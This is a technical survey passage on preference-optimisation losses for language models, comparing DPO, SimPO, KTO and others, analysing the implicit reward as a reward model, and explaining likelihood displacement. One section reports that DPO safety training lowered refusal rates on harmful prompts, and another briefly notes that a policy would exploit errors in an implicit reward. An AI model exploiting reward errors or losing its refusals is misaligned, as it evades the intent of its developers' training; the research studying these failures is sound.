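Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the separation could be a coincidence. For each of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, they computed the difference between the groups' average scores. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the one between pairwise and pointwise losses.

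If all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, no other way of splitting the eight losses into two groups of four gives as large a difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This is the smallest value the test can produce, however wide the gap. The p-value for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.014 on all four measures: ArenaHard, MT-Bench, and AlpacaEval with and without length control.

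Those four results come from the same eight trained models, so they are not independent confirmations. The test also treats each method's score as exact, so it doesn't show whether retraining the models would change the order.

With the 3-billion-parameter model, the p-values were 0.057 for AlpacaEval with length control, 0.014 without it, 0.014 for ArenaHard and 0.443 for MT-Bench. The pairwise losses thus led consistently on two measures, but by only about 1.5 points, compared with 5 to 7 points on the larger model.

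### Prompt-specific bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose an explanation based on the average score of all the responses to a prompt, which they call prompt-specific bias. A pairwise loss depends only on the margin between two scores, so its derivatives with respect to them add up to zero, and shifting both scores by the same amount does not change the loss.

The derivatives of a pointwise loss generally don't cancel. In the worked pair, DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with the same weight of 0.38. ASFT's preference term at β = 1 pushes the chosen response's log-odds up with weight 0.88 and the rejected one's down with weight 0.22. This imbalance adds pressure to raise both log-odds.

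According to this hypothesis, a model trained with a pointwise loss uses some of its capacity to adjust the average score for each prompt, which leaves less for pairs that are hard to rank. On an easy task the model has enough capacity for both, and on a very hard one extra capacity would do little to help it rank the difficult pairs. The pairwise losses should therefore have their largest advantage on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

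The researchers tested the hypothesis on a toy problem with tiny neural networks. Each prompt was a random number, and each response had a random quality score. In one version, they added 0.9 to the scores of both responses for half the prompts. Averaged over 1,000 runs, all the losses were equally accurate without this bias. With it, the results overlapped for networks with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were more accurate with three, and the difference disappeared above four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the variation in scores between prompts, as the hypothesis predicts.

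In the real 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores varied more between prompts after pairwise training than after pointwise training. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that pointwise training used up capacity. The researchers also likened a network with one hidden unit to the 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, and a network with three to the 8-billion-parameter model. Without a separate measure of difficulty, almost any pattern of results could fit the explanation.

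Testing KTO and BCO would have helped, because both shift the zero point of the reward, and cross-entropy with BCO's shift had already performed about as well as DPO on paired data. If prompt-specific bias causes the pointwise disadvantage, estimating the zero point well for each prompt should remove much of that disadvantage.

The findings apply to offline training on fixed preference pairs, and Gorbatovski and colleagues don't extend them to training on new responses. The chat results, unlike the mathematics results, depend on language models as judges. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

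### Other controlled comparisons

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 algorithms, each given the same budget and tested with three values for each of three settings. The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and more than 3,500 training runs. The table shows how often five of the resulting models beat the SFT model, according to a 7-billion-parameter judge.

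| Loss | Type | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | pairwise | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | pairwise | 64% | 49% |
| SLiC | pairwise | 48% | 52% |
| KTO | pointwise | 57% | 59% |

DPO did well on both tasks, but KTO beat the three pairwise losses other than DPO on dialogue, so the pairwise advantage doesn't hold everywhere. The evidence against it is limited, though, because each comparison used only 200 prompts and the judge was correct about 70% of the time. DPO was also trained on new responses here, a setting that Gorbatovski and colleagues did not study.

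Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K math problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and five runs per method. DPO averaged 49.8%. No variant was significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

This doesn't show that the variants are equally good. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, but the correction lowered the threshold to 0.05/19, or 0.0026, so the difference was not significant. Five runs are too few to detect such gains reliably when DPO's scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A software bug also kept the random seed from changing the order of the training data. Twelve of the 20 methods ended with identical losses under all five seeds, so it is unclear how independent the runs were.

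SimPO's settings may explain part of its poor result. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the chosen response's average log-probability per token must be 5 higher than the rejected one's before the modelled preference probability passes 0.5. That gap makes its tokens about 150 times as likely on average. The ranges recommended in the SimPO paper correspond to a gap of between 0.2 and 0.75. For mathematics with Qwen models, the best β that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for SimPO was 20, which is 200 times Li's value.

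Yet with the same settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO did best of the five methods Li tested, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Li attributes the reversal to model size and notes that SimPO's answers at 7 billion parameters followed the required format unusually well. All three pairwise losses also beat KTO at this size, although KTO had beaten DPO at 1.5 billion. Li's result resembles the pattern Gorbatovski and colleagues found with Llama and Qwen, but it rests on a single pointwise method.

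### Cheap runs and uneven tuning

The settings of a loss can matter more than the choice of loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with ordinary DPO, varying only β and the learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was smaller, corresponding to a win rate of 73%, and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model it started from.

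Good settings also didn't carry over reliably from one dataset to another. Mahadik and colleagues tried the same nine combinations of settings on two preference datasets, and for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination on the first dataset was the worst on the second, UltraFeedback. A developer who tunes a new loss for one dataset but runs DPO with settings from an earlier paper could therefore find an improvement that comes from the tuning rather than the loss.

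Published comparisons vary in how evenly they tune the methods they compare. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), most of the baseline scores in the main comparison come from the SimPO paper, while the new method's score comes from its own training run, though the paper reran two baselines with several learning rates for another comparison. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched more evenly. It tried seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then four learning rates with the two best settings of each.

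New papers continue to claim better results than existing methods. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a gain of about 6 points over every baseline on a Llama model. It also reports that CPO and KTO often failed to beat DPO. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's β and γ, which its authors consider hard to set, with a single threshold, and also reports better results. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) treats SimPO's advantage over DPO as a fact that needs explaining. In the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO beat DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval and 2.5 on ArenaHard with the larger Llama model, but trailed it by 1.3 in mathematics with the larger Qwen model.

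Researchers can easily produce such claims without intending to mislead, because training costs so little. One of Li's DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters took 20 minutes on a single H100, which costs about a dollar. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings of a new loss that is exactly as good as DPO, and scores vary between runs as much as Li's DPO scores did. The best of the ten will on average score about 3.5 points higher than a single DPO run, and all ten will cost about ten dollars.

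A fair comparison takes far more compute. Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours, while the one by Gorbatovski and colleagues took 651 GPU-days (about 15,600 GPU-hours), mainly because they tuned every method on several larger models.

Mahadik and colleagues found that developers can save compute by dropping weak DPO settings early. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. The loss on held-out pairs is a poor substitute for evaluating the partly trained models. Choosing the setting with the lowest held-out loss gave a model about halfway between the best and the worst, and for chat quality at 0.6 billion parameters, that setting was the worst of all.

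## The implicit reward used as a reward model

A policy trained with DPO can still score responses after training if the developer keeps the reference model. Together, the two models can rank new responses, label new preference pairs or supply the reward for reinforcement learning, tasks usually done by an explicit reward model. In most tests on chat data, the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately than an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. It is still useful for tasks where many errors are acceptable.

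### Scoring a new response

Scoring a response takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference model, since the implicit reward is β times the difference between their log-probabilities. An explicit reward model needs only one pass.

Scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because the implicit reward leaves out β log Z(x), which differs between prompts. In the earlier example at β = 1, responses A and B had true rewards of 2.0 and 0.8 and implicit rewards of 0.43 and −0.77. Suppose another prompt also has two equally likely responses, C and D, with true rewards of −1.0 and −3.0. Under the optimal policy, their implicit rewards are 0.57 and −1.43. C scores higher than A even though C's true reward is 3 lower, so a developer who kept every response scoring above 0.5 would keep C and discard A.

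The gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt doesn't have this problem. A scores 1.2 higher than B, and C scores 2.0 higher than D, under both the true and implicit rewards, so a developer can compare gaps from different prompts.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model on the same data, starting from Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The training sets were UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogue dataset and Arena, a set of chatbot comparisons. They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own training set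 and on pairs from five other datasets.

On held-out pairs from the training set, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across all tests on unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

Datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using the smaller Gemma model. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 models write new responses, which GPT-4 then compared. The explicit reward model did better in both cases.

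### Judging and generating

One proposed explanation is that the implicit reward is harder to learn. Raising a response's implicit reward means making the policy more likely to write it, so the model seems to need to learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them, and for many problems finding an answer is much harder than checking one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that a policy's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the policy almost never generates a correct answer. One such policy multiplies the reference model's probability for every correct answer by the same factor, relative to the incorrect ones. To achieve a margin of δ, the total probability of correct answers has to grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 148 when δ = 0.5 and β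 = 0.1. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, this policy still needs billions of attempts to generate one.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, to test whether a model must be able to generate good answers to judge them accurately. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit reward model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The implicit reward model generated no valid routes, even for the networks in its training set. The task is artificial, but it shows that a model's implicit reward can be accurate even when the model can't generate good answers.

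### Why wording matters

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how each kind of reward depends on individual tokens. A language model converts text into a list of numbers, the hidden representation, that captures much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the whole response by a single list of weights, **u**. The language model has a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary and uses these to compute the next token's probability.

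For simplicity, the analysis keeps the hidden representations fixed and trains only these final weights. After one step on a pair, the explicit reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by an amount proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

Here h is a hidden representation and the brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in the same direction. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. The reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response should therefore also rise, even if the two responses share no words.

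The corresponding formula for the implicit reward sums one term for each combination of a token in $\bar y$ and a token in the training pair. Each term's coefficient depends on whether the two tokens are the same. If they differ but each would be plausible in the other's place, the coefficient is usually negative, which reverses the effect of similar representations.

For example, suppose the policy generates a single token, with probability 0.5 for "good", 0.4 for "great" and 0.1 for "bad", and a training pair prefers "good" to "bad". The update changes the three log-probabilities by 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4, in units of the step size. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of "great" falls as that of "good" rises, although the two words mean nearly the same.

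Razin and colleagues proved that, with fixed representations and one-token responses, the implicit reward does not generalize to tokens missing from the training data. Training changes only the weights of tokens in the training pairs, so the reward difference between two unseen tokens stays at zero and accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if their representations separate good responses from bad ones. The assumptions of fixed representations and one-token responses are both unrealistic, so the theory needs support from experiments on ordinary models.

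### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested this prediction in a small experiment. They took prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed. They then trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement, updating all the weights. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction, as it did with "great" in the example.

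The main experiments used six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the models trained on UltraFeedback chat data, GPT-4.1 changed the wording of the test responses by paraphrasing them or translating them into French and Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For the models trained on mathematics, a different set of mathematics pairs served as the change of wording, and the new subjects were chat and code. The table shows average accuracy.

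| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones with new wording in both settings, and after mathematics training the implicit models fell almost to chance. The gap remained when the researchers removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they trained explicit models on the representations of both unfinished and complete responses.

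Two of the results need more explanation. On held-out chat pairs, the implicit reward was 11 points less accurate than explicit reward models, whereas Lin and colleagues had found no difference. Razin and colleagues suggest that held-out pairs resemble a change of wording, since their content is similar to that of the training pairs but their words differ. That should have been true in the earlier study too, so the choice of models or training settings probably matters. When models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit reward was 10 points more accurate. The theory predicts that explicit models will lose their advantage there, but not that they will fall behind, and Razin and colleagues leave open why they did.

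### Labelling new pairs with DICE

The implicit reward from a DPO-trained model can label preference data for another round of DPO. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed this method, called DICE, in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They sample several responses to each prompt from a model that has had one round of DPO, then compute each response's implicit reward. The response with the highest reward becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one. They then run DPO on these pairs, with the current policy as the new reference model, and can repeat the process. Because they only compare responses to the same prompt, omitting β log Z(x) from the reward does not affect the ranking.

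The raw scores favoured long responses. In the first round, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, while UltraFeedback's pairs show almost no such difference. DICE therefore subtracts a length-proportional penalty from each score and searches for the penalty that makes the average length difference as small as possible. With a penalty of 0.023 per character, chosen responses were on average 21 characters shorter than rejected ones. DICE also mixes in pairs from the original preference data to limit the damage from wrong labels.

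DICE raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 8.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and by 9.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, without new human labels or an outside judge. Chen and colleagues report that DICE was competitive with explicit reward models trained on the same original data.

Other results are less favourable. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of a similar procedure on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using each kind of reward model as the labeller in turn. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 10.1% after ordinary DPO to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward and 13.9% with labels from the explicit one. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, reran the first round of DICE on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Even in their best run, the win rate against the SFT model fell from 84.9%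 to 82.9%, although an outside reward model scored the responses slightly higher than before. The policy's KL divergence from the SFT model rose from 17 to 62, so self-labelling can change a policy a lot without raising its win rate.

A model can also label responses when prompted to act as a judge. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on labels of this kind and compared its judgements with its implicit reward. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed 50% to 52% of the time over three rounds, about the rate expected by chance. The disagreement doesn't show which of them was wrong. Training only on pairs where they agreed, with a penalty for disagreement, worked better than using either one alone.

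### Choosing which pairs to train on

The implicit reward can also select pairs from an existing dataset without changing their labels. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with DPO to score every pair in four datasets. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and trained other models on them. A pair with a small gap has a larger weight in the DPO gradient, so a model should learn more from it than from a pair with a large gap.

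The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The selected pairs matched or beat the full dataset every time. But on Skywork, a random tenth of the data did too, which suggests that the full dataset was an easy baseline to match. The selected pairs beat random selection by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

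The selection worked less well for training explicit reward models. For three of the four datasets, training on all the pairs gave a higher total score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward model accuracy, than training on the selected pairs. With the selected Skywork pairs, accuracy on the reasoning questions was 61%, compared with 84% for the full dataset and 63% for a random tenth of it.

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap rather than its size, so they first pick pairs in which the rejected response scores higher. Some of these pairs are hard, but others may be mislabeled. FocalPO, by contrast, got better results than DPO by giving less weight to badly ranked pairs. Selection errors still do less harm in Qi and colleagues' method than in DICE, because each selected pair keeps its original label.

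### Scores for tokens and steps

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Rafailov and colleagues developed this reading in "From r to Q\*", a 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper that treats each token as a separate action. If each term measured its token's contribution, DPO would provide feedback on each token from labels on whole responses. This would be useful in mathematics, where a checker can verify the final answer but not identify which step went wrong.

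For the exact optimal policy, the reading is sound. Adding up the terms for the first t tokens gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x), \qquad V(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

V is a kind of average reward over the ways the reference model might finish the response, weighted towards high rewards. Before the first token, it equals β log Z(x). Each token's term is the change in V, so a positive term means that the token raised this average.

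A trained policy is not the exact optimum, and the DPO loss depends only on each response's total log-ratio in the data. In the three-token example from the start, the policy gave "Yes", "please" and the end marker probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, and the reference model gave them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The whole log-ratio of 0.69 therefore comes from "please". A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 would have the same total and the same loss, but the whole log-ratio would come from the end marker.

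Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training the log-ratio on complete responses leaves its scores for unfinished responses poorly determined, so these scores may reflect formatting or other accidental features of successful solutions. Their targets include Implicit PRM, which trains the log-ratio with cross-entropy on correct and incorrect solutions and then uses it to score individual steps.

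An alternative, IPVRM, keeps the log-ratio but trains it on every prefix. For the first t tokens of a solution, it computes β times the average log-ratio per token and trains this number to predict whether the finished solution was correct. A correct first step in a failed solution gets a negative label, but the same step also appears in solutions that succeed, so over many samples the score should approach the chance of success from that point.

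The table compares these methods with Q-RM, an explicit reward model, on two Qwen3 models. "Best answer" is the accuracy from choosing the highest-scoring of several solutions. "Wrong step" is the F1 score for finding the incorrect step in a solution.

| Reward | Best answer, 0.6B | Wrong step, 0.6B | Best answer, 8B | Wrong step, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Implicit PRM | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
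| IPVRM | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |
| Q-RM (explicit) | 27.1 | 38.2 | 47.3 | 45.3 |

DPO's implicit reward scored close to the explicit model at choosing among complete solutions, but at finding the wrong step it was 10 points behind on the small model and 3 points behind on the larger one. The test solutions for that second task were also formatted differently from the training solutions, so the poor scores may partly reflect the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found. But IPVRM uses the same log-ratio and was tested with the same change of format, so much of the weakness must come from training on complete responses only.

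Gao and colleagues then used the scores in reinforcement learning, alongside a program that checked the final answers. Adding DPO's token-level scores raised the average result for two of four models and lowered it for the other two. Adding IPVRM's scores raised the average for all four, by 0.1 to 2.8 points.

### Agreement on the policy's own responses

Held-out pairs are an indirect test of a reward that will be used to score the policy's own responses. He et al. tested the implicit reward directly on such responses. At five points during one pass over Anthropic's dialogue data, they sampled two responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, ranked each pair by implicit reward and asked GPT-5.2 which response was better.

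| Share of training completed | Agreement with GPT-5.2 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.3% | 57.2–63.3% |
| 40% | 55.9% | 52.8–58.9% |
| 60% | 55.6% | 52.5–58.7% |
| 80% | 54.4% | 51.3–57.5% |
| 100% | 54.6% | 51.5–57.7% |

Every interval lies above 50%, so the implicit reward contains some information about quality. But by the end, it disagreed with the judge on 45% of pairs. Two samples from one policy are often similar in quality, which makes them hard to rank. DICE avoids some of this difficulty by pairing the highest-scoring of several responses with the lowest-scoring one.

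Ultra-DPO uses this weak signal during DPO training itself. Alongside the usual loss on human-labelled pairs, the policy writes new responses and receives its own implicit reward for them. The extra term moves the weights in the direction

$$\lambda\,(\beta_1 - \beta_2)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where λ is the weight of the term, β₁ scales the implicit reward and β₂ is the KL penalty on the new responses. When β₁ is larger than β₂, responses that have already become more likely than under the reference model become more likely still. The term therefore amplifies what the policy has learned from the labelled pairs, including its mistakes.

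Adding the amplification term with λ = 0.03 raised the win rate against the SFT model from 83.1% to 87.8%. Larger values lowered the final win rate. At λ = 0.05 it peaked at 86.9% and then collapsed to 54.9%, and at λ = 0.10 it ended at 2.2%.

The implicit reward is accurate enough to choose among complete responses similar to the training data, and to select pairs that already have labels, where a mistake only means choosing a less useful pair. It can label new pairs if the developer corrects for length and keeps human-labelled pairs in the training data, although an explicit reward model may do this better. It is too inaccurate to be the only reward in reinforcement learning, because the policy would learn to exploit its errors. Scoring individual steps requires training on prefixes, and comparing scores for responses to different prompts is unsound however accurate the model is.

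## What the margin leaves undetermined: falling probabilities and wrongly ranked pairs

A pairwise loss built on the implicit reward depends on the policy only through ρ, the difference between two log-ratios. If δ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, then

$$\rho = \delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}}$$

The loss therefore measures how far training has moved the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities from its value under the reference model. It doesn't fix the level of either probability, so both can fall. In the worked pair, the chosen response's log-probability went from −42 to −43. The loss also doesn't fix the sign of $\delta_\theta$, so a policy can improve on the reference model and still be more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one.

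### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Many chat models trained with DPO work well, so displacement is probably benign in much ordinary training. In mathematics, almost any displacement does harm because few answers are correct.

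*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains why the DPO loss permits falling probabilities. The KL penalty in RLHF covers every possible response, but the paper proves that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, the policy can move probability to responses outside the dataset without paying a penalty. If one of those has at least as high a reward as every response in the dataset, the only reason to leave any probability on a dataset response is that doing so lowers the penalty. Each dataset response's share of the penalty is proportional to u log u, where u is the ratio π/π_ref, and this is lowest at u = 1/e. The optimal policy therefore gives each dataset response at most about 37% of its original probability. The chosen response in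 the worked pair has a log-ratio of −1, so it is exactly at this limit.

This result concerns optimal policies, so it doesn't show that training will reach such a solution. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) studied training itself in *3D-Properties*, using a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first, then fell along with that of the rejected ones, while two responses absent from the data became more likely.

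Yan and colleagues blame an imbalance in the gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ times as large as the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability, a factor of about 20 in the worked pair. But this imbalance comes from differentiating with respect to probabilities, since the derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are always equal in size. A fuller explanation has to consider how the two responses interact inside the network.

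### Why similar responses cause the largest falls

A language model scores each possible next token z by taking the inner product of **v**, its hidden representation of the text so far, and $\mathbf{W}_z$, the token's list of weights. Training changes both **v** and $\mathbf{W}_z$.

Suppose both responses in a pair are single tokens. A DPO step moves **v** in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y_w} - \mathbf{W}_{y_l}$, so the score of any token z changes in proportion to

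$$\big\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\; \mathbf{W}_{y_w} - \mathbf{W}_{y_l} \big\rangle$$

When the two responses have similar weights, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common. Suppose each token's weights are a single number that runs from agreement to refusal, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". Training on a pair in which "No" is preferred to "Never" moves **v** by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, towards agreement. For a small step, in units of the step size, the scores change by 0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". If the model's probabilities were 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the log-probabilities change by 0.91, −0.09 and −0.34. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss requires, but only "Yes" has become more likely.

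The example leaves out the changes to the tokens' weights, which push the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues proved that if **v** stays fixed and only those weights change, the probability of the chosen token in such a pair never falls. Displacement in this setting therefore requires changes to the hidden representation.

They observed the same effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to output one token indicating whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

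| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "yes", "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", "Yes" after a space |

The displacement in the last row is benign, because the probability went to other ways of writing the same answer. In the other rows, where the two responses meant nearly the same thing, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. IPO gave similar results. Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single example,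 and also in a further test without SFT.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $\mathbf{V}_w$ be the sum of the hidden representations at each position of the chosen response, and $\mathbf{V}_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle \mathbf{V}_w, \mathbf{V}_l \rangle - \|\mathbf{V}_w\|^2$$

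A high CHES score means that the two sums point in similar directions and that the rejected response's sum is large. To test the measure, researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The higher a group's scores, the more the chosen responses' log-probabilities fell, though they rose in the groups with low scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of their final hidden representations predicted displacement.

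### Training to refuse that lowered refusal rates

The most serious example came from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models that already refused most harmful requests refuse even more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in a test set called SORRY-Bench. The researchers ranked refusals above answers and used a reward model to break ties.

DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could have competed with refusing.

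For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so these pairs resembled "No" against "Never". Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. Sampling responses from the current policy improved results in other experiments, such as those with BPO, but here it produced many pairs of near-duplicates because the model already behaved mostly as intended.

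The remedy that worked best for Razin and colleagues was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because the raw score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. This raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that the rate fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Another dataset, whose responses came from many models and were labeled by humans, caused no displacement even without filtering.

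*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes keeping the ambiguous pairs but treating them only as comparisons that give some information about an unknown objective, instead of fitting a fixed loss to them.

### Remedies in the loss

The simplest change to the loss is to add an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which raises the chosen response's probability regardless of the margin. This term hurts when the chosen responses aren't worth imitating, and in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO did better without its SFT term.

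DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -h_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

In the worked pair, the chosen response's log-ratio is −1. With λ = 5, the penalty is 5, which cancels the difference of 5 between the log-ratios, so the margin falls from 0.5 to 0 and the loss returns to its starting value of 0.69. The upward push on the chosen response is now six times the downward push on the rejected one. Once the chosen response regains its original probability, the penalty is zero and DPOP is the same as ordinary DPO.

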